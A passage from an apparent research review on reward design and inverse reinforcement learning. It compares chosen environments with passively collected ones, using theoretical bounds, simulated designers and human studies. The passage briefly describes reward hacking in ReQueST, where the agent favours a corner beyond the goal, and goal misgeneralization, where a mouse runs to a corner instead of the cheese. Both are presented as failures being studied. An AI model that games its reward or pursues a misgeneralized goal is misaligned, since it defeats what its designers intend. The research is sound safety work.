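A real reward may have many unknown parts, unlike Alice's single unknown penalty. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh work out how quickly a learner can find all of these parts. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward by watching an agent that already acts well under it. In their model, a world has d states, each with its own unknown reward. The learner decides how actions lead from one state to another, then sees what the agent would do in every state.

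If the learner can build any environment it likes, O(log(d/ε)) environments are enough to find every reward to within ε, on a scale where the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. The O means that the number grows no faster than a constant times this expression. The proof gives a procedure:

1. Group the states into pairs. In each pair, let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state, which shows which one it prefers. Keep the winners and repeat until only the best state is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
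2. In every remaining state, let the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise.
3. Adjust α separately for each state, halving the range each time, until the agent is almost indifferent between staying and gambling.

With 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, this takes about 7 environments to find the best state, 7 to find the worst, and 7 more for the halving, or 21 in all. The number is small because the agent's behavior in each environment gives a separate yes-or-no answer for every state. If each environment gave only one such answer, the halving alone would need 98 × 7 = 686 environments. A designer watching one car drive down one road is much closer to this second case.

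Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic for a learner to have such complete control, so they also study one that must choose from a fixed set of environments. Their program is greedy, meaning it looks only one step ahead. For each environment, it finds the smallest volume of candidate rewards that the agent's behaviour could rule out, and it picks the environment where this minimum is largest. If the best possible plan can guarantee to rule out a certain volume with n environments, the greedy program comes within ε of that volume after at most n ln(V/ε) environments, where V is the starting volume. To fall short by no more than 1% of V, it needs at most 4.6 times as many environments as the best plan.

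The proof depends on diminishing returns, meaning that an observation never rules out more candidates later in the process than it would have earlier. This lends some support to He and Dragan's choice to look only one environment ahead. But the proof assumes an agent that makes no mistakes and measures the volume of candidates guaranteed to be ruled out, whereas their program uses the average information from a noisy designer. The proof also compares the greedy program only with the best plan, so it does not show how much better the program is than choosing environments at random.

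### When environments arrive on their own

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare chosen tasks with passively collected ones more directly. An agent works for one person on a series of tasks. Each task has its own known reward, such as points for parking a car. The person also has an unknown reward, for things like courtesy to other drivers, which is the same in every task. If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find the unknown reward to within ε after O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations. It uses the same halving as in Alice's case, with the task's known reward in place of the discount on the red-eye.

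In the passive version, the tasks can arrive in any order, including the least helpful one. The agent proposes a behaviour for each task. If the behaviour falls short of the best by more than ε, this counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates what she wanted. Amin and colleagues prove that when the reward is linear in d features, an agent can keep its mistakes to O(d² log(d/ε)), however many tasks arrive.

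The agent keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in the space of weights that contains all the remaining candidates, and acts on the reward at its centre. Each mistake reveals which side of a cut through the centre contains the true reward, so the agent discards the other side and fits a smaller ellipsoid around what is left. With d features and weights between −1 and 1, the agent makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, or about 385 for six features and ε = 0.1. If the person demonstrates only one trajectory each time, this bound grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

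Amin and colleagues also prove that on the worst sequence of tasks, every agent makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. An adversary can force these mistakes by going through the features one at a time and setting each task's reward so that the agent has an even chance of being wrong. These tasks are much like the questions a good program would choose, but here the agent makes its mistakes while performing the tasks.

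The active bound limits the number of demonstrations, while the passive bound limits only the number of mistakes and allows any number of uneventful tasks between them. An agent might complete 10,000 ordinary tasks before a rare one exposed a fault. If the same task comes up every day, the agent can copy the first demonstration and never err again, while learning almost nothing else about the reward. Passive collection can therefore produce good behaviour in recurring situations, even if it never identifies the true reward.

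The passive guarantee also requires the person to notice when the agent has done badly. Amin and colleagues say that a failure she doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. That is reasonable when she is the judge of her own preferences, but it leaves out the oversights that matter here. If Alice doesn't notice that her ticket includes an overnight leg, she still has a bad night, and the assistant gets no correction.

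### What no environment can settle

Some differences between rewards can't be detected in any environment. Rescaling a reward or adding the same amount to every state doesn't affect behaviour. In Amin and Singh's example, four states worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour as states worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A reward of zero everywhere also fits whatever the agent does, since it makes all actions equally good.

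Amin and colleagues prove that knowing the task rewards removes all of this ambiguity except the added constant. In Alice's case, the known rewards are ticket prices. If each dollar counts as −1, the program can measure the red-eye penalty in dollars. The constant is harmless in their model because the agent never finishes its task. If the agent could finish early, a bonus for every step would give it a reason to take longer.

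Other ambiguities come from the limits of a particular environment, such as a route on which every flight has an overnight leg. Amin and colleagues prove that when all the available behaviours score the same on some combination of features, the learner can't find the weight on that combination, even if it can set the task's reward freely. If the behaviours differ only slightly, the learner can find the weight, but less accurately.

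### A feature that every candidate leaves out

All these results assume that the true reward is among the candidates, or close to one of them. Suppose that no feature records lava, and take two environments that are identical except that one has lava across the shortest route. Each candidate reward gives a trajectory the same score in both environments, so it leads to the same route. The two environments have the same expected information gain, so the program can't use it to favor the one with lava. Expected regret doesn't help either, because no candidate penalizes driving through the lava.

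Choosing environments could even do worse than sampling them at random. If lava occurs mostly on open ground, where the recorded features rarely conflict, a program that looks for such conflicts will propose open ground less often than random sampling would.

The older statistical methods have the same weakness. Wiens (2009), in *Robust discrimination designs*, notes that they all assume one of the rival models has the right form. He gives an example with two curves, 50 possible settings and 20 observations. If one of the curves is exactly right, a good plan that uses at least six settings puts 14 of the observations at a single setting, close to where the curves differ most, but if both curves may be slightly wrong, the best plan in one case spreads the observations over ten settings. With precise measurements, protecting against this error lowers the chance of detecting the difference from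 71% to 54% in the worst case.

Earlier work by Wiens showed that an even spread of observations gives the best worst-case chance of detecting that a model doesn't fit. For reward design, this is an argument for including some environments that the program did not choose for disagreement. A log of ordinary use doesn't provide an even spread, though, because most of it will cover a few common situations.

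One reply to the objection is that the designer can notice odd behaviour and add the missing feature, but she has to see it first. If lava appears in a tenth of the proposed environments, she has a 61% chance of seeing some within nine rounds. If it appears in one environment in a thousand, the chance is under 1%. She also can't notice what the display leaves out. If the assistant shows Alice only the prices and stops that it records, she can't see the overnight leg either. A designer who looks at random environments can notice lava in the same way, so this reply gives chosen environments no advantage over random ones.

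The designer's answers can also suggest that a feature is missing. Suppose the assistant doesn't record whether a flight is a red-eye, and Alice insists on a $7 daytime flight over a $5 red-eye, both nonstop. According to the program's features, she gets nothing for the extra $2. If the program has her correct price weight and assumes β = 1, it gives this choice a probability of 12%, which is high enough to treat as carelessness. Three such choices in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 600, and a program that checked for improbable answers could then ask her what it was missing. With β = 5, a single such choice would be enough, at about 1 in 22,000. In either case, the program first has to happen upon a search that offers her such a choice.

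A second reply is to give the program a richer set of candidate rewards. This doesn't require the designer to write complicated rewards. Mindermann and colleagues let the designer choose among simple proxies while the program maintains a probability distribution over more complex true rewards. The formulation by He and Dragan also allows a neural network to compute the reward from raw input. Such a network could in principle respond to the colour of lava even if nobody had listed colour as a feature.

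But more candidates require more questions. Estimating the penalties for 20 extra features to within $1, if each is between $0 and $16, would take 80 more noise-free questions. In the passive bound of Amin and colleagues, increasing the number of features from six to 12 raises the limit on mistakes from about 385 to about 1,540. Many of the new candidates will also disagree about things nobody cares about, such as the colour of the other cars. And a larger set doesn't guarantee disagreement where it is needed, since several neural networks trained on the same data can share an error.

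The program could also use novelty search, which looks for environments different from any it has already shown. This method ignores the candidates' predictions, so unlike information gain, it doesn't require any candidate to penalise lava. It does require a measure of difference between environments. If the program computes that measure from the recorded features alone, lava won't make an environment count as new. If it compares raw images, lava will count as new, but so will irrelevant details such as an unusual sunset. Novelty search therefore suits environments with a few adjustable properties better than realistic scenes, which can differ in too many ways to try. He and Dragan did not include it in their comparison.

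### Less uncertainty and less regret

Even with the right features, a program can learn a lot about the true reward without improving the agent's behaviour much. In the halving example, each answer from Alice provides exactly one bit of information. Suppose that after each answer the assistant estimates her penalty as the midpoint of the remaining range, and that in later searches the red-eye saves a random amount between $0 and $16. The assistant then buys the wrong ticket only when the saving is between its estimate and her true penalty. The average loss falls as follows.

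| Questions answered | Remaining range | Average regret per search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $16 | 67 cents |
| 1 | $8 | 17 cents |
| 2 | $4 | 4 cents |
| 3 | $2 | 1 cent |
| 4 | $1 | 0.3 cents |

The first answer saves her 50 cents per search and the fourth saves less than one cent, though both have the same information gain. The savings shrink because a smaller error in the weight leads to fewer wrong purchases and makes each one less costly. After one or two answers, the program would do better to ask about something else.

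He and Dragan substitute information for regret, which is exact only once the agent knows the true reward. An agent that has removed half of its uncertainty may have removed nearly all of its regret or almost none. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* works with regret directly and proves that if the highest expected regret over a set of environments is zero, the average of the remaining candidate rewards leads to optimal behaviour in every environment in that set. The guarantee covers only that set, and the program calculates regret from its own belief, so zero regret would not rule out bad behaviour around lava if every candidate reward ignored it.

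Passive collection has the advantage of letting a designer estimate how often the agent will fail in ordinary use. If she tests 30,000 environments drawn at random from those the agent will meet and sees no failure, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If she instead chooses environments because they are likely to cause trouble, a failure shows that a fault exists but not how often it will matter, and good behaviour in all of them is weak evidence about the failure rate in ordinary use.

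### Environments outside the generator's range

A program can propose only environments that its generator can produce. He and Dragan's generator varies the starting positions of the other cars and the obstacles, but the other cars always drive at a constant speed, so the program will never propose an environment in which one brakes suddenly. If two rewards differ only in how they treat sudden braking, they will remain equally plausible however many rounds the program runs. He and Dragan acknowledge that their method works best when the development environments include everything the agent will meet later, and that otherwise failures may appear after deployment.

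Random sampling from the same generator also has this limit. Data from real use can include events the designer never thought of, such as another driver braking, which is a reason to collect data passively in the world even when a simulator is available.

The two approaches can also be combined. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows people to build new environments between rounds, so a designer who learns of a gap can widen the set. The development set could also be a dataset covering several million miles of driving, as He and Dragan suggest. If a fault appears in one recorded scene in 10,000, a log of 300,000 scenes will contain about 30 examples. The designer could not watch the whole log, but a program could search it and show her one of these examples, as long as at least two of its candidate rewards would make the car act differently there.

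## Experiments with simulated designers

In a simulation, the researcher hides a true reward from the program being tested. A second program, the simulated designer, has access to this reward and answers the first program's questions. Most experiments find that choosing environments or questions works better than drawing them at random, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on what information the random method was given.

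### Merging into the left lane

In He and Dragan's experiment, a simulated car had to move to the leftmost of three lanes, past two cars and two traffic cones. They fixed one set of weights on the six features as the true reward. The 91,000 deployment environments come from the same generator as the 274,000 development environments, but the other cars start within a narrower band centred on the simulated car. The test favours the method, because the program could have proposed environments much like those used later for deployment.

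The experiment compared three ways of picking the next environment. The first picked the environment with the highest expected information gain. The second, passive collection, drew one at random from the development set. The third picked the most difficult environment, where difficulty is the sum of 1/distance over all the cars and cones, so closer objects count more. This third rule stands in for a designer who deliberately tests the most crowded scenes but ignores what her reward already gets right.

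All three methods started from the same environment and ran for nine rounds. The agent then planned with the average reward in the program's belief, and the researchers measured its regret in 500 randomly drawn deployment environments. Since all three methods used the same inference and planner, any difference came from the choice of environments. Choosing environments by information gain led to lower regret than either alternative, whether the designer revised her reward for each environment separately or for all of them together (p < 0.05). It also led to lower regret than following the designer's latest proxy literally, but that comparison mostly tests the value of keeping a belief about the reward.

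He and Dragan plot the regret without stating its values. They describe the repetitions as six random initial environments in the main text and as five random seeds in the appendix, a discrepancy that could affect statistical significance. They don't name their statistical test, but if each start counts as one observation and information gain performs better every time, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.03 for six starts and p = 0.06 for five.

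They also measured how well each proposed environment exposed the errors that remained:

ratio = average regret in the proposed environment / average regret over the deployment environments

The ratio divides average regret in the proposed environment by average regret in a typical deployment environment. Both averages are over rewards drawn from the program's belief, and regret is measured against the true reward. If average regret is 10% in the proposed environment and 2% in the typical one, the ratio is 5. The program can't calculate this ratio because it doesn't have access to the true reward. Choosing environments by information gain produced the highest ratios. The difficulty rule kept proposing similar crowded scenes in which the car already behaved well, probably because the designer had fixed the problems there in earlier rounds. One environment chosen for information gain was a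 fairly empty road with two other cars, where the simulated car crashed.

This is good evidence that chosen environments can expose wrong weights sooner than random ones. We can learn little from it about the other two faults, because the true reward used the same six features as the designer's proxies, so none was missing, and nobody built a misleading correlation into the development set. The designer's errors were also partly artificial, since He and Dragan found that the proxies quickly came close to the true reward once the designer had several environments, and so made the designer noisier as the set grew. A more careful designer might have needed less help on this task.

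### Caution in place of a question

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their cautious robot in Lavaland, a grid of dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The designer's training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. One robot followed the designer's proxy reward literally. The cautious robot scored each cell by the lowest of the rewards sampled for it. The researchers counted how often each robot entered lava.

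Four versions of the task covered ignored and spurious features:

- **An unused indicator.** The robot could detect lava, but no lava appeared on the training map, so the designer's weight on it was arbitrary.
- **Two sensors that stop agreeing.** On the training map, both sensors identified every cell correctly. On the test maps, lava looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
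- **Raw readings.** The robot received 50 numbers per cell, and nobody had built a lava indicator. The designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain.
- **A classifier.** The designer trained a program to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, then wrote a reward for the labels.

The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one. In the two-sensor version, a reward based on either sensor would have fitted the training map, so the robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised. It also avoided lava when it had only raw readings, because rewards that penalised the strange readings fitted the training map as well as the designer's reward did. The classifier version was harder for both robots, partly because the classifier could label lava as a target before the reward was calculated.

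The raw-readings result supports the idea that candidate rewards computed from raw input can disagree about a feature nobody has listed. A program that proposes environments could use that disagreement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot asked no questions and chose no environments, so the Lavaland experiments don't compare chosen environments with passively encountered ones.

Lavaland suggests that a cautious agent would be a stronger baseline. The agents that He and Dragan compared planned with an average reward, and a cautious agent might have avoided some of the same failures without further work from the designer. But in a similar grid, Liampas found that a cautious robot took very safe routes and earned much less reward until it was nearly certain what the designer wanted.

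A cautious planner also needs a reference point. If the features are shifted so that one action scores zero on all of them, that action's reward is zero under every sampled reward function. A worst-case planner will then choose it unless the alternative scores higher under every sampled function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results with the average features of the robot's behaviour on the training map. They expected the best choice to vary between situations, so making an agent cautious still takes some design work.

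### Choosing questions in one environment

Mindermann and colleagues tested their questions about rewards on two tasks. In one, the agent picks one of 100 flights, each described by 20 random features. In the other, it crosses a 10-by-10 grid containing 20 objects, approaching the "hot" ones and avoiding the "cold" ones. The program presented 20 questions about a single training environment, and the researchers measured regret in 100 random test environments.

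In the main comparison, each question offered the designer five rewards. Selecting them for information gain led to substantially lower regret than selecting them at random, and the advantage grew over successive questions, as in the halving example. Building each question one reward at a time worked as well as picking the best of 10,000 random questions and took much less computation.

Letting the simulated designer choose from all 10,000 rewards worked best at first, but small random menus worked better after as few as five questions. Given the full set, she keeps selecting rewards that produce the best behaviour in the training environment, so her later answers add little. A small menu may contain only rewards that lead to mistakes, and her choice then shows which mistake she minds least. A new environment can have a similar effect by removing the option that was best before.

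Another experiment used a true reward with hundreds of terms for interactions between features, while the questions still used simple weighted sums. When the inference allowed for interactions, the program could learn them from the designer's answers. When the inference assumed that the true reward was also a weighted sum, the belief narrowed around the wrong reward and regret stayed high. A designer who watches only the remaining uncertainty could mistake this for success.

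The random questions are a fair control for the selection rule, but they don't directly test random environments. The experiments also don't test the method's weakness with features absent from the training environment, because every flight in the training search had values for all 20 features and the training grid contained all 20 objects.

### Is it the choice or the variety?

Using more environments may help even if they are picked at random. Liampas tested this by asking each question in a batch of random environments. With the single-environment method, regret came close to zero after about 50 answers, but the program never fully identified the true reward. With batches of ten environments, the program fully identified it after one question, which required ten answers. With batches of five, it needed 15 answers when every question came with a new batch and 30 when it asked five questions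 per batch.

In another test, each batch introduced features absent from all earlier batches. The program then needed about 40 answers to reach optimal behaviour, still fewer than the single-environment method needed with every feature present from the start. Choosing environments at random can therefore help a lot when each one has a good chance of containing a new feature. It would help less with a feature that appeared in one environment out of 10,000.

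*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* separates the effect of choosing environments from the effect of simply varying them. The simulated person demonstrates the task instead of writing a reward, and the program picks environments by expected regret. In a small maze with three goals and several lava cells, the program could add walls before each pair of demonstrations. It found all three goals in three rounds. Neither random walls nor a fixed maze revealed all three.

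The expert always walks to the nearest goal, so the program learns about another goal only if the walls make it the better destination. Random walls seldom did this, and they sometimes shut the expert in, so the demonstration taught the program nothing. In a second maze, the researchers kept random walls away from the start, but the program still had not discovered some goals after eight random rounds. Of these experiments, the mazes make the clearest case for choosing environments instead of randomizing them.

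The larger tests used a continuous maze and three simulated bodies: the one-legged Hopper, the running HalfCheetah, and Swimmer. For the bodies, the environments varied in gravity and body proportions. Each method received 50 demonstrations, either all in the original environment or spread over five environments (ten for the maze) from a set of 20. The researchers then trained new agents on the learned rewards in ten unseen environments. In the table, a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 100, and the ranges are one standard error.

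| Task | Original environment only | Random environments | Chosen environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 52 ± 7 | 53 ± 12 | 71 ± 2 |
| Hopper | 34 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 52 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 16 ± 7 | 40 ± 11 | 35 ± 13 |
| Swimmer | 44 ± 8 | 53 ± 5 | 69 ± 12 |

Using a random variety of environments raises the average score over the four tasks from about 37 to 51, and letting the program choose the environments raises it to 57. Choice helped in the maze and Swimmer but not in the other two tasks. Even those two gains are uncertain, because if the runs are independent, the 18-point gain in the maze is about 1.5 times its standard error and the 16-point gain in Swimmer about 1.2 times. In the 20 environments from which the program could choose, the advantage is 16 points in the maze and 35 in Swimmer, but a designer cares more about environments that the program hasn't seen.

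Two details weaken the case further. The researchers deliberately included one maze in which the agent couldn't move, so a demonstration there revealed nothing. The random method always started with the original maze and drew nine of the other 19, so it had a 47% chance of wasting demonstrations on that maze. The regret rule consistently avoided it, which is a real advantage, but its size depends on how many useless environments the set contains. In Swimmer, an agent that copied the expert's actions from the original environment scored 130 in the unseen ones, so that task hardly needed a learned reward.

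The experiment still rules out the simple alternative of collecting more data in the original environment. In the continuous maze, extra demonstrations there brought no significant improvement, while the program that chose a new environment after every five demonstrations kept improving until about the 25th demonstration. Picking environments at random avoids the heavy computation that choosing them requires. Five rounds of choosing took between half a day and a full day on one machine, depending on the simulated body.

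### Asking about imagined behaviour

The programs described so far pick environments from a set or rearrange a few objects. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that generates new behaviour for a person to label. ReQueST first trains a model of how the environment works on recordings of an agent acting at random. It then uses this model to generate trajectories, and the person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and together they form the reward model.

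ReQueST looks for trajectories with four different objectives:

- **Uncertainty.** The networks disagree most about the labels.
- **High predicted reward.** The reward model approves of the behaviour, so the person can catch it if the model is wrong.
- **Low predicted reward.** The reward model considers the behaviour dangerous, which supplies examples of unsafe states that ordinary data rarely contain.
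- **Novelty.** The trajectory is far from anything the person has already labelled.

For each objective J, the program searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory according to the world model. With λ at zero, the program can propose something impossible if it would be informative. A large λ keeps its proposals realistic but may exclude the rare case that matters.

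The most striking results come from a simple navigation task, in which an agent must reach a goal in a square that has a trap in the upper right. The agent starts in the lower left corner during training, far from the trap, but in the test it starts in the upper right corner and has to get around the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never fell into the trap. Two baselines learned from trajectories the agent had actually taken in the training environment. In one, the agent followed the current reward model, and in the other it moved at random. Neither baseline learned to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

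Reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high predicted reward for behaviour nobody wants, also appeared before deployment. The initial demonstrations moved up and to the right towards the goal, so the reward model at first predicted even higher rewards in the upper-right corner, beyond the goal. The high-reward objective therefore produced questions about that corner. The person labelled it neutral, and later questions moved back to the goal.

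These results show what passively collected data can miss, but the task almost guaranteed that the baselines would miss it, because they used labels only for places the agent visited and the trap was far from its usual route. ReQueST could request labels for any point on the map. Reddy and colleagues also tried a fairer baseline that draws random examples from the same source as ReQueST. Compared with this baseline, ReQueST learned faster in navigation and handwritten digit recognition, and earned clearly more reward in an image-based car-racing game. Part of the large gap in the first comparison therefore came from access to new situations, and the rest came from choosing among them.

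The digit task shows how much that access matters. The person's initial labels covered the digits 5 to 9, and the test used 0 to 4. A method restricted to the training images could never query the test digits, but the generator had learned from images of all ten. On the digit and navigation tasks, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse, when its models were tested under training conditions. If deployment resembles the data already being collected, ordinary examples are at least as useful as generated ones.

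The best balance between realism and information also differed by task. Unrestricted questions were essential in navigation, an intermediate λ worked best for digits, and realistic trajectories were necessary in the racing game. The game's unrestricted trajectories were hard to interpret, so a person might not have been able to label them.

No single objective was best in every task. Dropping the uncertainty objective hurt performance in navigation and digits, while performance in the racing game depended most on the search for unsafe behaviour. The novelty objective helped with digits at first but later used up labels on similar images. He and Dragan's method relies on information gain alone, so where a program estimates its own uncertainty poorly, a direct search for unsafe behaviour may find failures that the method would overlook. All of these comparisons used only three random seeds,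 so small differences between the objectives may not be reliable.

### Environments that train the agent

A related method generates environments to train an agent without consulting a designer. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn the wrong goal even though the reward is right. In one task, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. The mouse may learn to run to the corner instead of to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere in only one training maze out of 1,000, the mouse loses at most 0.1% of the achievable reward through this mistake, so ordinary training may never correct it.

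Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training on a fixed mix of mazes can produce such an agent whenever the share of revealing mazes is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training. Their alternative is minimax regret, in which an adversary program selects the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps selecting mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. In theory, the trained agent's score is within the allowed shortfall of the best possible score on any mix of mazes from the set.

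Ordinary training on passively sampled random mazes needed about 10% of the mazes to be revealing in two of the tasks and 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The strongest version, which could edit mazes as well as replay them and had access to the best possible score in each, worked at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one maze in 100,000.

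This version did worse than random sampling in a task with keys and chests when it had to estimate the best possible score from what the agent had already achieved. The revealing mazes had few chests, so the agent seldom achieved a high score by chance. The program therefore underestimated how far the agent fell short of the best possible score in those mazes and ranked them too low.

To use minimax regret, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable signal of the true reward in the revealing environments, which reward design lacks. Their simulator rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese wherever it is. If a designer had mistakenly rewarded reaching the corner, the adversary would calculate regret from that reward, and a mouse that ignored the cheese would appear perfect. The method corrects an agent that has misunderstood a good reward, but it can't detect a mistake in the reward itself.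 The researchers acknowledge that real rewards may fail in these unusual cases, and suggest that future methods treat the goal as uncertain there.

### What a simulated designer leaves out

Simulated designers usually make the kind of mistakes the program is built to handle. Mindermann and colleagues used the same formula to generate the designer's answers and to interpret them, with β set to 0.5 in both. In He and Dragan's experiments, the two values of β differed, but the form of the model was the same. The simulated person in ReQueST labelled states according to the true reward. These experiments can't show how much of the advantage would remain if real designers make other kinds of mistakes.

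The problem is especially serious for overlooked features. A simulated designer consults the true reward every time, so it never misses a feature that the reward penalises. It is likely to correct a bad red-eye purchase once the program presents one. These experiments therefore test whether a program can find revealing environments, but not whether a person would see what is wrong in them.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) measured how much reward inference suffers when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. They describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she hasn't noticed a cheaper, larger one beside it. A robot that thinks she saw both will conclude that she likes paying more for fewer peanuts.

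The researchers simulated this in four grids with lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route among those she had considered, and the robot interpreted her demonstration using a different list of routes. They tested five kinds of mismatch, with 24 cases of each, and compared the robot's results with those it would have achieved using the correct list. The median loss was zero for every kind, because the robot often behaved just as well with the wrong list. When the best route was on both lists and one list contained the other, the average effect was also close to zero, with a loss of 0.04 if the robot's list was too short and a gain of 0.04 if it was too long.

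In the worst kind of case, the person's and the robot's lists of routes overlapped, but only the robot's included the best route. The loss averaged 2.06 and reached as high as 24.7, where reaching the goal was worth 2. The person might have to choose between two bad routes, and the better one could be the worst on the robot's list. The robot then inferred that she had deliberately rejected every better route, and learned roughly the opposite of what she wanted.

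A small, natural bias can have a similar effect. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to treat a "goal" as the place to finish. The best route avoided the lava and ended elsewhere, so she demonstrated a long route through lava instead. The robot then formed a badly mistaken belief about her reward, with a loss of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues tested demonstrations, but they point out that proxy rewards involve the same assumption. When Alice writes a proxy, the program compares it with all the others she could have written, as though she had considered them. Suppose she never notices overnight legs, and the program keeps showing her searches like the earlier one, with a $6 red-eye and an $8 daytime flight. She writes the price-only reward each time. With β = 1, the program's estimate of the probability that she minds red-eyes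 falls from 50% to 23% after one search, 9% after two and 3% after three.

Searches with only daytime flights would have left that probability at 50%. The program chose the red-eye searches because her answer would be strong evidence about the penalty. For the same reason, these searches mislead the program most when she misses the overnight leg.

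## Studies of people and language models designing rewards

Unlike a simulated designer, a person has to notice a problem, work out its cause, and find numbers that fix it, and can fail at any step. Most studies of people examine a single step. Only He and Dragan had people write rewards for both chosen and random environments.

### Fourteen roboticists

After their simulated merging experiment, He and Dragan ran the same driving task over Zoom with 14 robotics experts, all from their own institution. The experts spent ten minutes learning the features, then wrote rewards to produce the driving they preferred. Over four rounds, one of three methods picked each new environment: expected information gain, a random draw, or the difficulty rule that favours crowded scenes. The order of the methods varied so that practice would not favour one of them.

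He and Dragan had no true reward to compare the results with, so they counted how often driving based on the finished rewards broke their seven driving rules in the deployment environments, checking every rule at each time step. Rewards written with the help of information gain led to fewer violations on average than those written with random draws or the difficulty rule. He and Dragan show this result in a chart but don't state the averages or report a significance test.

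The experts also watched what their current reward made the car do in each proposed environment, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements about its driving. By these ratings, information gain found stronger edge cases than the difficulty rule did. He and Dragan don't claim that information gain beat random draws on this measure, the comparison that matters for passive data collection. They also contradict themselves about the scale, saying that a lower score means better driving but using the inverse of the score to mark edge cases.

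The near-misses that broke none of the seven rules come from this study. He and Dragan picked them for their high ratings, so the examples show that such cases occur but not how often.

The violation count is a weak measure of what an expert overlooked. Each of the seven rules is a threshold on something the six features already record, such as speed, steering effort or distance to a cone, so the count would miss any forgotten consideration outside those six. He and Dragan don't report that any expert added a feature, so the study provides evidence about wrong weights but little about missing features. Every violation also counts equally, so three time steps of hard braking add more to the total than one time step of hitting another car.

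It is unclear how many reward designs the experts wrote. He and Dragan give a total of 36, from four rounds, three methods and three random seeds. If that is the total for the whole group, the 14 experts had only nine sequences of four rounds to share. If each expert wrote 36, there were 504 designs, but at five minutes each the work would have taken every expert three hours.

In the 2020 workshop version, He and Dragan designed the rewards themselves to match their own idea of good driving. They used 11 features instead of six and hid from themselves which method had produced each environment. Information gain again led to the fewest violations. It was also better than the difficulty rule at finding environments where the current reward led to more violations than it did in deployment. The blinding may have been imperfect, since the difficulty rule tends to repeat similar crowded scenes,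 which its inventors could probably recognise. The 2021 study removed the worst problem by having other people design the rewards, but it used the same kind of simulator and tests, and doesn't mention hiding the methods from the experts. The agreement between the two studies is therefore only modest support for information gain.

### The work of revising a reward

When a new environment exposes a fault in a reward, the designer has to fix it without breaking what already worked. Ratner and colleagues measured how much easier this becomes when people write a separate reward for each environment and a program combines them. They recruited 30 people online to set weights with sliders for five small grids, and 60 to do the same for a robot arm moving around a table, a vase and a person. Everyone tried both this method and writing one reward for all the environments. Writing separate rewards took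 51.4% less time on average, led to 69.8% less regret in environments the participants hadn't seen, and was rated 84.6% higher for ease of use.

Some of this gain could have come from the program's inference rather than from dividing up the work. To test this, Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the rewards that people had written for all the environments at once. Regret in the grids fell, as expected, but writing a separate reward for each environment still did better in both tasks.

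Across three more grid studies with 80 people each, designing separate rewards took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret. However, the difference in time was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. When every environment contained all the features, the two procedures performed about equally well, because the designer had to consider every weight for every environment.

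Ratner and colleagues measured how many rewards would produce the desired route in each grid. When few would, people took longer to find one, but the rewards they found led to lower regret elsewhere, because such a grid rules out more of the alternatives. In those grids, separate rewards no longer had a significant advantage in regret. An environment that gives the program a lot of information is therefore likely to be harder for the designer. He and Dragan compared their methods after equal numbers of rounds. If the environments with high information gain also took the experts longer, a comparison after equal amounts of time would show a smaller benefit.

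Ratner and colleagues also showed participants the route or arm movement that the true reward would produce, which a designer does not usually get to see, and asked only for weights to match it. If Alice were likewise shown the right ticket for every search and had only to find the weights, she would be unlikely to overlook red-eye flights. The study therefore measures how well people turn a known goal into weights, not whether they remember everything they want.

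Practising designers have to do both, and they mostly work by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight publications whose research teams described how they arrived at a reward for a self-driving car. All eight teams started with a linear reward and adjusted its weights or features this way until the car learned to drive acceptably.

Booth and colleagues studied how this habit affects the result. In their grid, the agent's true score is the number of time steps on which it isn't hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The designer sets four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. If being hungry but not thirsty earns at least as much as being fed, the best plan is to stay by the water and keep drinking. The 30 experts also chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and 68% of them overfitted their reward to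 those choices.

Here, a reward is overfitted to certain learning contexts (combinations of an algorithm, its settings and an environment) if some other reward does worse in them but better across the full range of contexts. In computer experiments with 5,196 rewards for this grid, Booth and colleagues changed the algorithm, the learning rate or how heavily the agent discounted the future. The rankings of the rewards under different choices were largely uncorrelated.

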